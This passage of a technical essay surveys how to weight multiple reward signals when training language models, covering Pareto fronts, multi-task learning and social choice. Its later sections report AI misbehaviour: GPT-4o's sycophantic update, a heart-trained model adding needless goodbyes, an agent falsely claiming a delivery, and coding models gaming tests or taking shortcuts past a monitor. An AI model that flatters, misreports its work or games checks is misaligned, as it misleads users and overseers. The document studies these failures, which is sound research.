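The same reasoning works for any two policies. Using the first with probability t and the second otherwise gives average scores of t times the first result plus (1 − t) times the second. Every point on the straight line between two achievable results is therefore achievable, so the set of achievable results is convex. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states that the results of all stochastic policies form a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. At any point on the edge of a convex set, a straight line can touch the set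 without cutting into it, and the slope of that line gives weights for which the point is optimal.

Language models are stochastic policies, so a model can write script C half the time and script D the other half without a separate coin toss. Lu and colleagues cite *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) for their claim, but according to the survey, the problem arises only with deterministic policies, and mixtures of the policies found with linear weights are enough when stochastic policies are available.

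The drawback of the coin toss is that every answer is either completely unhelpful or completely unsafe, whereas the third policy might score 0.4 on both helpfulness and safety every time. A developer who needs every answer to be tolerably safe may prefer the third policy. Changing the weights would not produce it, because one of the first two policies has a higher weighted total at every step. Rewarding an answer only when both scores are at least 0.3 would work, because only the third policy would then earn any reward.

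### Networks too small to mix

The convexity argument assumes the model can represent every mixture. A network of limited size may be able to learn either of two behaviours but not both at once. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem for a simple linear network that predicts several quantities from the same input.

If the network's hidden layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do as well as possible on every task at once. The Pareto front is then a single point, and any positive weights lead to it. In narrower networks, the tasks compete. Hu and colleagues studied the two extremes, one hidden unit and one fewer than the number of tasks. The achievable results form several curved surfaces. Balanced results can lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet, and no fixed weights can reach them there.

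Hu and colleagues confirmed this on three tasks from a robot-arm dataset, using a network with one hidden unit. They tried 100,000 random sets of fixed weights, and nearly all the results favoured one or two tasks. Two methods that rebalance the tasks during training found more balanced solutions that the fixed weights had missed. They also prove that choosing at random between two trained networks, as in the earlier coin toss, makes the front convex, so fixed weights can reach every point on it. This requires keeping both networks.

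One hidden unit for three tasks is an extreme case, and it is unclear how often large language models are this short of capacity. Lu and colleagues argue that a language model's results depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way. That makes training harder, but it doesn't by itself make the front non-convex, because the front's shape depends only on which results the model can achieve. Lu and colleagues also suggest that limited capacity may be one reason changing the weights gained little for two of their models.

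### Flat stretches and the penalty for drift

Even on a convex front, the weights may not determine the result. In the example, the front is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A helpfulness weight above 0.5 leads to (1, 0), and a weight below 0.5 leads to (0, 1). At exactly 0.5, the policies at both ends have the same weighted total, and so does every mixture of them. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that whenever several deterministic policies are optimal for a reward, all their mixtures are optimal too. With equal weights, (0.5, 0.5) is therefore only one of many optimal results, and which one training produces depends on where it started and on chance.

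A developer who wants a particular point on a flat stretch of the Pareto front can mix policies directly. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the mix never needs more deterministic policies than there are objectives, provided the developer always prefers an improvement in one objective when the others stay the same.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model removes the ambiguity, because each set of weights then has exactly one best policy. Suppose the three results in the example belong to three possible responses to one prompt, the starting model writes each a third of the time, and the penalty strength β is 0.1.

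| Weight on helpfulness | Best result without penalty | Best result with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | (0, 1) | (0.29, 0.68) |
| 0.50 | Any mixture of the first two | (0.48, 0.48) |
| 0.55 | (1, 0) | (0.68, 0.29) |
| 0.60 | (1, 0) | (0.83, 0.15) |

With the penalty, the balance shifts gradually as the weight changes. At a weight of 0.50, the scores are slightly below 0.5 because the policy still writes the third response 16% of the time. A weaker penalty reduces this shortfall but makes the balance more sensitive to the weight. With β at 0.01, raising the weight from 0.50 to 0.51 moves the scores from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.88, 0.12).

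This also limits what changing weights can achieve. If the weights eventually settle and training continues long enough, the policy should approach the one that the same fixed weights would give, as with the multiplier in constrained training. Any improvement in the final policy has to come from factors outside this argument, such as training that stops early or gets stuck, limited data, or scores that don't match real quality.

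### A better result or the same result sooner

Changing weights could still save time by reaching the same result sooner, as Lu and colleagues also claim. Their hypervolume method saved no steps: averaged over three algorithms, it needed 64.0 to reach its Pareto front, compared with 63.8 for fixed weights. Their gradient method needed fewer steps, but its training runs took 24 hours on average, compared with 14 for the hypervolume method on the same hardware. If runs with fixed weights take about as long as those with the hypervolume method, the gradient method reaches its front later than fixed weights do.

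SAW sets weights according to how much each reward varies. The case for using it is stronger because it adds little time per step. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the format reward levelled off noticeably earlier with SAW than with equal weights, while correctness improved at about the same speed.

The time spent searching for weights also counts. If a developer needs 20 runs to find good constants and an adaptive rule produces an equally good policy in one, the rule saves 19 runs. But adaptive rules need tuning too. Lu and colleagues considered four formulas for the hypervolume factor and, for the gradient method, three learning rates, four learning-rate schedules and three values of the constant μ, which controls how fast the weights change.

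### Lessons from multi-task learning

A similar dispute arose in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, each with its own loss. The standard approach minimises a fixed weighted sum of the losses. Many researchers proposed methods that rebalance the tasks at every step, often by comparing their gradients, and reported better results. Two studies in 2022 found that most of this advantage disappeared when networks were properly trained on the fixed sum.

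*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tests a plain sum, in which every task has a weight of 1, with standard protections against overfitting such as stopping training early and penalising large parameters. No specialised method consistently beat this sum on three image datasets. On the dataset with 40 labels for each face, the slowest method took about 35 times as long to train as the plain sum.

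Most of this evidence comes from supervised learning, but Kurin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots on 10 or 50 tasks. Again, no specialised method was significantly better than the plain sum. With 50 tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours, while three specialised methods took more than a week. Earlier studies had reported a clear advantage for PCGrad, one of the specialised methods. Kurin and colleagues believe that one of these studies got poor results from the plain sum because the rewards had not been normalised.

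Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, tuned the fixed weights instead. They trained models to translate English into two languages. For each pair of languages they trained 54 models, combining nine ways of dividing the training between the languages with six learning rates. For French and Chinese, all the specialised methods landed on the Pareto front traced by the fixed weights. In most of the runs they examined, the methods that could change the weights hardly changed them.

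For French and Romanian, which had much less data, a fixed split of about 30 to 70 was best for both languages on test data. The specialised methods stayed close to equal weights and did clearly worse. Calculating separate gradients also more than halved training speed. When Xin and colleagues used that computing time to train a network four times as deep with fixed weights, every trade-off between French and Chinese improved.

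The two studies differ on how well equal weights work. On a dataset of street scenes, one task's loss was about ten times as large as the other's. Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were competitive there, but most of the best trade-offs that Xin and colleagues found gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. A year later, Hu and colleagues pointed out that Xin and colleagues' theoretical argument depends on convex losses, which neural networks don't have. Hu and colleagues didn't dispute the measurements, and no one has yet explained why fixed weights worked so well in those experiments.

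#### A schedule that beat every fixed split

Several of the same researchers later found an exception. In *Order Matters in the Presence of Dataset Imbalance for Multilingual Learning* (2023), Choi, Xin and colleagues trained a model on 41 million English-French examples for 400,000 steps. They then added 610,000 English-Romanian examples and trained on both for another 50,000 steps. The results went beyond the trade-off front reached with fixed splits, with much better Romanian and little loss in French. Restarting the learning rate without changing the split did not produce this gain.

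Overfitting partly explains this. A fixed split repeats the small Romanian dataset throughout training, so the model memorises it before it has finished learning French. Introducing Romanian in a short second phase avoids this, and the model also learns Romanian faster because it already knows French. With two large datasets, French and Chinese, the schedule did not help.

Something similar might happen with reward models, because true quality can fall when a policy trains on an imperfect reward for too long. A schedule that uses an easily exploited reward only briefly could then beat every fixed weight. This is only a hypothesis, because Choi and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

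It is also uncertain how far the earlier findings apply to language models trained with several rewards. Xin and colleagues left reinforcement learning as an open question, and the weights in the robot experiments divided effort between tasks, not between qualities of a single answer. Lu and colleagues tested PAMA, a language-model method based on one of the older specialised methods. Training with PAMA gave an accuracy of 34% to 38% on the mathematics problems, compared with 76% to 84% for fixed weights. But they had to rebuild PAMA from its published description, and its answers were close to the length limit, so the reproduction may have been at fault.

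### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test must give adaptive and fixed weights the same amount of compute, including the runs used for tuning. If researchers try 20 versions of an adaptive rule, they should also choose the fixed weights from 20 runs. They should standardise the rewards for both methods. Otherwise the adaptive rule may perform better only because it corrects a difference in units, which rescaling would fix with almost no extra compute.

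Researchers also need to tune the learning rate for each method and repeat the training with several random seeds. Xin and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers try only three widely spaced learning rates. The choice of rates changed the best result six to seven times as much as the random seed did, so repeating runs with different seeds isn't enough to rule out a lucky learning rate.

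The final measure should be independent of the rewards used in training, since a policy can raise those rewards without improving. It also needs an agreed way of weighing the objectives. In the translation experiments, for example, one method beat two others when French counted for 90% of the evaluation but lost to both when the languages counted equally.

#### How the language-model studies measure up

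Lu and colleagues ran their three sets of fixed weights in two experiments that used the same model and mathematics problems but different training settings, including the learning-rate schedule. The table compares the accuracy, length in tokens and clarity of the gradient method with those of one set of fixed weights from the other experiment.

| Algorithm | Gradient method | Fixed weights, other experiment |
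|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 | 83.7%, 650, 0.970 (efficiency-focused) |
| REINFORCE | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 | 79.8%, 872, 0.994 (balanced) |
| RLOO | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 | 83.0%, 565, 0.967 (efficiency-focused) |

Most of the gradient method's advantage disappears. Picking the best fixed setting afterwards favours the fixed weights, and the REINFORCE figure comes from the fastest of three runs. But the training settings clearly mattered a lot. With RLOO and the same accuracy-focused weights, answers averaged 677 tokens in one experiment and 1,100 in the other.

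The baselines also included no fixed weight on conciseness below 0.25, although the gradient method soon reduced that weight to about 0.2. Retraining with the method's average weights held constant would show whether changing the weights helped or the method had simply found better constants. *Focal Reward* came closer to this test by freezing its weights, but only at their initial values.

He and colleagues tested SAW with standardised rewards and an outside benchmark, but only against equal weights. They evaluated each model four times, which reduces test noise but not the variation between training runs. That variation may be large. When Liu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same task, GDPO was 1.7 percentage points more accurate than GRPO. In the SAW study, it was 0.7 points less accurate. Differences in the test may explain part of this 2.4-point swing,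 which is larger than any of SAW's gains over equal weights.

AdaReward's gains are larger, were measured on outside benchmarks and hold with standardised rewards, but the comparison used only one set of fixed weights for each algorithm. Pang and colleagues compared their adaptive multiplier with five fixed coefficients, and it did not clearly outperform them.

The comparison by Moskovitz and colleagues comes closest to the standard, with equal tuning, repeated runs and a separate measure of quality. The adaptive multipliers performed better, but the comparison used only GPT-2, a small, old model.

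## What feedback from the environment can and cannot settle

A fair comparison of weightings needs a measure of quality that does not come from the training rewards. For a chatbot, an obvious measure is how users react. Meta and OpenAI have both trained models on user reactions and tested them on live users, and in both cases the model developed a bad habit that the tests did not reveal.

### More hearts and more goodbyes

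Han and colleagues chose heart emojis as their signal partly because users who gave them tended to come back. When the share of messages with a heart on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up. These correlations may arise because people who already like the assistant both give hearts and return.

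The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The training signal weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 for all three versions, and predicted hearts at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
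| Average predicted chance of a heart | 2.21% | 2.60% | 2.93% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the increases amount to about 100 and 280 more hearts per million messages. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.7% to 19% for the smaller increase and 19% to 37% for the larger.

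The reward model ranked the three versions correctly, but the predicted chance of a heart rose by 18% and 33%, somewhat more than actual hearts did. The correlation of 0.95 between predictions and real reactions came from ten earlier versions, none trained directly for hearts, so it doesn't show that the predictions stay accurate once a policy is optimising them.

In their introduction, Han and colleagues write that the model gained hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, but their own results show losses on both. They put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero point. The gap of 0.25 points is easier to interpret, because if it were the same on every prompt, annotators would prefer the response of the version without the heart reward about 56% of the time. Part of the loss may come from the training budget, since a higher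 weight on hearts left less training for the other two objectives.

The policy learned the bad habit of ending conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users often give a heart to close a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the version with a weight of 0.3 said goodbye after every message.

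The live test could not expose the needless goodbyes, because a heart given for one counts as much as any other heart. The researchers found the problem by reading conversations, and it was worst in the version with the best test result. They suggest a conditional reward that counts predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is high, but they did not try it.

Hearts also give little information about some things that matter to users. The reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

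### An update that users liked in tests

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update's training added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment. It says that each change, including those to memory and to the freshness of the data, may have contributed, and it has published no experiment that separates their effects.

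The explanation is plausible, because adding a new reward dilutes the old ones even if their weights stay the same. Under GRPO, a single reward has a correlation of 1 with the advantage. Adding an unrelated reward with the same weight and spread lowers that correlation to 0.71. OpenAI has not disclosed its reward weights, so outsiders cannot calculate the effect on GPT-4o.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy. It launched the model because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The users' ratings may well have accurately recorded what they liked at that moment. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over qualitative concerns even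 when user tests look good.

### Checks that miss what happened

Flattery can't raise the score given by a program that checks results, but the score reflects only what the program was written to check. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that build practice tasks for a smaller model, along with the programs that score those tasks, in *EnvOpt*. In one task built by the baseline, an ordinary coding agent, the model had to deliver audio clips by an authorised route and report the delivery status accurately.

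In two recorded attempts, the model first tried a route it had no permission to use, and the tool rejected the call. The model apologised for the error in one attempt, but in the other it claimed that it had delivered the clips. In both, it later obtained permission, completed the delivery and received full reward.

The attempt with the false claim earned the reward because the clips did arrive in the end. The claim carried no penalty because the checking program checked only the final state, not the conversation. Under GRPO, the two attempts would have equal advantages, so training would not favour the honest one. Huang and colleagues propose having an independent agent review each checking program. In a file-archiving task, this review led to a program that checks the sequence of actions as well as the result.

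Training can teach a policy to seek out such gaps. In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained a coding model to fix bugs in real software, with tests as the reward. In a second run, a monitor also reviewed the model's commands and penalised shortcuts, such as looking up the original fix online. The table gives averages over three benchmarks.

| Training | Passed, no shortcut flagged | Passed, shortcut flagged | All passes |
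|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| Tests and monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

The policy trained without the monitor scored almost 8 percentage points higher on the tests alone, but 20 points lower when only passes that the monitor did not flag were counted. Because the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the final measure, the policy trained with it may also have learned shortcuts that the monitor overlooks. The team tried to limit this by adding newly discovered shortcuts to the monitor's list during training.

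Coding agents can also exploit tests without further training, if they can see the tests while they work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks with visible tests of single features, and held back tests that combined those features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. Their pass rate on the hidden tests was at most 21 percentage points lower on tasks that need fewer than 10,000 lines of code, but the gap reached 100 points on tasks that need more than 25,000. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up memorised test inputs.

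Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, although some of it must come from ordinary bugs, since features that work separately can fail together. Both have the same consequence for a developer who relies on the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none closed the gap.

### Rare, late and costly outcomes

Accurate outcomes may still be too scarce to train on. The Qwen Team had a language model classify how professional programmers responded to a coding assistant over 535,737 exchanges. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of responses were neutral, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive. Satisfied users mostly went straight to their next request.

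Such feedback also needs its own weight. When the team trained a model to imitate these conversations, the model averaged 41.8% on three coding benchmarks. Giving replies that users had criticised a lower weight of 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and leaving those replies out lowered it to 37.2%.

Some outcomes arrive long after the response that caused them. Han and colleagues warn that user retention is much harder to predict than hearts. A script that deletes the wrong backup may cause no complaints for months. Serious failures can also be too rare to show up in testing. If a script destroys data once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will miss it about 90% of the time.

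Checking large pieces of work also takes a lot of effort. A complete software project can need hundreds of tests, so the Qwen Team tried an AI evaluator that inspects the code and runs its own checks. With the best set of instructions, it picked the version with the highest test score 67.4% of the time, from at most four versions of each project. For work of this size, the outcome signal is again a learned judgement that can be wrong.

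### How reliable a score is and how much it matters

Even accurate and plentiful outcomes would leave part of each weight undecided. A weight combines two quantities:

weight on a score = reliability × value

Reliability is how much a measured outcome improves, on average, for each additional point in the score. Value is how much one unit of that outcome matters.

Suppose the developers of the coding assistant test its scripts in a sandbox. In every 100 runs, one more point of helpfulness goes with 10 more finished tasks, and one more point of safety goes with 2 fewer losses of data. If preventing a loss is worth as much as finishing 10 tasks, the weights are 10 for helpfulness and 2 × 10 = 20 for safety, which matches the ratio the developers had copied. If preventing a loss is worth 50 tasks, safety should get ten times the weight of helpfulness. More runs would make the figures of 10 and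 2 more precise, but they can't determine how many unfinished tasks are as bad as one loss of data.

Separating the value judgement from the measured effect of a point also deals with the arbitrary units of reward models. If a retrained safety model spreads its scores twice as widely, each point will prevent one lost file instead of two, and the weight will halve automatically. The value judgement stays the same, and people can discuss it more easily because it is about tasks and lost files rather than points.

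A reward model's reliability has to be measured again as the policy changes. For example, "bye" was a sign of a pleasant conversation until the policy learned to produce it for reward. HERO and RLAnything both use outcomes to keep scores reliable. HERO ranks working answers above failed ones, and RLAnything retrains its reward model on results.

Recommender systems provide a worked-out formula for reliability. Social networks rank posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions, and Facebook once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. According to internal evidence, the high weight on the angry reaction led to more misinformation and toxicity. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, prove that, in a simple model with independent errors, the best weights for users are

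wₖ ∝ faithfulnessₖ / varianceₖ

Faithfulness is how much more often users react in a certain way to a post they value than to one they don't. Variance measures the random error in predicting that reaction. Each reaction's weight is proportional to its faithfulness divided by its variance. If likes have a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.1, and shares have 0.4 for both, the ratios are 3 and 1, so likes get 75% of the weight even though shares are more faithful.

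Milli and colleagues tested the formula on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. Its weights gave users more value than Facebook's own weights or weights based on faithfulness alone, and the top-ranked links contained less misinformation. But to calculate faithfulness, they had to assume what users value. They counted a "love" reaction as one unit of value, and gave every other reaction a value equal to its correlation with "love". The data determined those correlations, but not whether "love" was a good measure of what users value. As they point out, a platform could survey users instead.

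Meta's live test leaves the same question open. A heart weight of 0.3 brought 28% more hearts, but the helpfulness score fell by 0.25 points. Han and colleagues considered 0.1 a healthy balance, which is a judgement about what matters, not a measurement.

One reply is to measure both quantities by their effect on a further outcome, such as how many users return. The weights would then follow from data, but only because someone had decided that returning users are what matters. That measure can be misleading, since people may return to an assistant because it flatters them.

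### Harsanyi's theorem

Choosing the value part of a weight resembles the older economic problem of how to combine the interests of several people. In 1955 John Harsanyi used a theorem to argue for adding them up. The theorem also applies to objectives such as helpfulness and safety if each objective takes the place of a person.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states the theorem for lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known probabilities. Each person's ranking of the lotteries must follow expected utility theory, which values a lottery by the average utility of its outcomes. The overall ranking must follow the same theory. It must also respect unanimity: if a lottery is at least as good for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. The overall ranking then has to match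 a weighted sum:

U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) recounts that Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves a counterpart to Harsanyi's result for reinforcement learning with several reward functions. His proof could not simply be carried over, because it assumed a finite number of outcomes, whereas an agent may have infinitely many possible histories.

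For reward models, the theorem supports using a weighted sum only when its conditions hold. Unanimity implies that if two lotteries are equally good for every person, they are equally good overall. In the earlier coin-toss example, mixing completely helpful answers with completely safe ones averages 0.5 on both objectives. Under the theorem, the developer must value this mixture as much as answers that all score 0.5 on both. A developer who needs every answer to be tolerably safe does not, so no weighted sum of these scores can represent that developer's preference.

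The theorem also does not determine the weights. As Greaves explains, multiplying a person's utilities by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves that person's ranking of lotteries unchanged. If the utilities are doubled, the weight must be halved to keep the weighted sum the same. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes the same point about equal weights, which the theorem cannot guarantee unless the scale of the utilities has an independent meaning. Bradley-Terry scores have a unit, annotator noise, but it does not measure importance.

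There is a long philosophical dispute over what such a sum measures. Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank risky choices, which may differ from how well off they are. Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory supplied one. Neither view settles how to compare one person's scale with another's.

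AI researchers also use the theorem to justify combining the preferences of many people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this argument and criticises preference aggregation on practical, political and foundational grounds.

### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result depends on everyone using the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that the result fails when people's probabilities differ. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what should replace the fixed weights in that case.

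In an example from Critch and Russell, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get by sharing. Critch and Russell prove that no robot with fixed weights can follow this plan.

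The weights have to shift according to how well each person predicted what the robot sees, a result that Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, also derives:

new weight ∝ starting weight × probability the person gave to the observation

The weights start at 0.5 each. If the cake is red, they change to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, and sharing it is worth 20.

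The formula separates evidence from value, much as a reward weight does. Observations determine how much each weight changes, but Alice and Bob have to agree on the starting weights before the robot observes anything.

The formula makes sense for several reward models that predict the same thing, because the more accurate ones should count for more. But if it compared a helpfulness model with a safety model, safety would lose weight merely because harm is harder to predict. That difficulty doesn't make safety less important, so poor predictions are a reason to build a better safety model.

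Some economists would reject the shift even for Alice and Bob. Greaves cites an argument by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that people have authority over their own tastes, but that we need not defer to their beliefs about facts. On this view, the robot should correct the beliefs and keep the agreed weights, which here means sharing the cake.

### Voting instead of adding

Rankings have no units, so combining them avoids the problem of comparing scales. But it creates another problem. Suppose three people rank scripts B, C and D:

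| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | C | D |
| 2 | C | D | B |
| 3 | D | B | C |

Two of the three people prefer B to C, two prefer C to D, and two prefer D to B, so majority voting produces no best script. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective one while respecting unanimity, avoiding a dictator and comparing any two options without regard to the others. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) concludes that the last requirement must be dropped, which means the collective choice between B and C must be allowed to depend on how people rank D.

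Borda count gives each option points for its place in each person's ranking, then adds the points. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) applies this and other voting rules to whole policies. The paper calls adding up everyone's reward functions the naive solution. Doubling one person's rewards changes that sum but not how that person ranks the policies, so it doesn't affect the Borda count.

Voting still requires a value judgement, because someone has to decide which models get a vote. One vote per person is a widely accepted principle, but it is much less clear that helpfulness, safety and brevity should have one vote each. Adding a second helpfulness model would also give helpfulness a second vote, just as it would double the weight of helpfulness in a sum.

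### Letting users choose the weights

Developers can also leave the value judgement to each user, by training a model whose balance can change afterwards. An early method was *Rewarded Soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023). It trains a separate policy on each reward, always from the same starting model, and then averages their parameters:

θ = λθ_helpful + (1 − λ)θ_safe

The user picks λ, and no further training is needed. The averaged policy only approximates the policy that training on the weighted reward would give, although it usually came close in the experiments. WARM later averaged reward models in the same way.

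Preference-conditioned policies need only one model, which takes the desired balance between rewards as part of its input. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), for instance, trains a model on responses labelled with their reward scores, so that the user can request a combination of scores in the prompt.

PoEM, the 2026 method for previewing a mixture of rewards, can serve the same purpose. It combines trained policies during text generation, so users could change the weights with every request, but every answer would require running all the policies.

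The units on a slider marked "safety: 0.6" are as unclear as those of a developer's weight. Users can judge a setting more easily from sample answers at several slider positions, or from measured results such as how often the assistant asks for confirmation. The GPT-4o update is also a warning that people may choose an agreeable assistant over one that serves them better.

User-chosen weights are easiest to defend when the consequences fall on the user alone. Someone who runs scripts in a disposable test folder can reasonably prefer script D, which deletes files without asking. An employee working on shared company files would expose colleagues to that risk too. Developers can therefore let users adjust the balance only among policies that meet a fixed safety limit.
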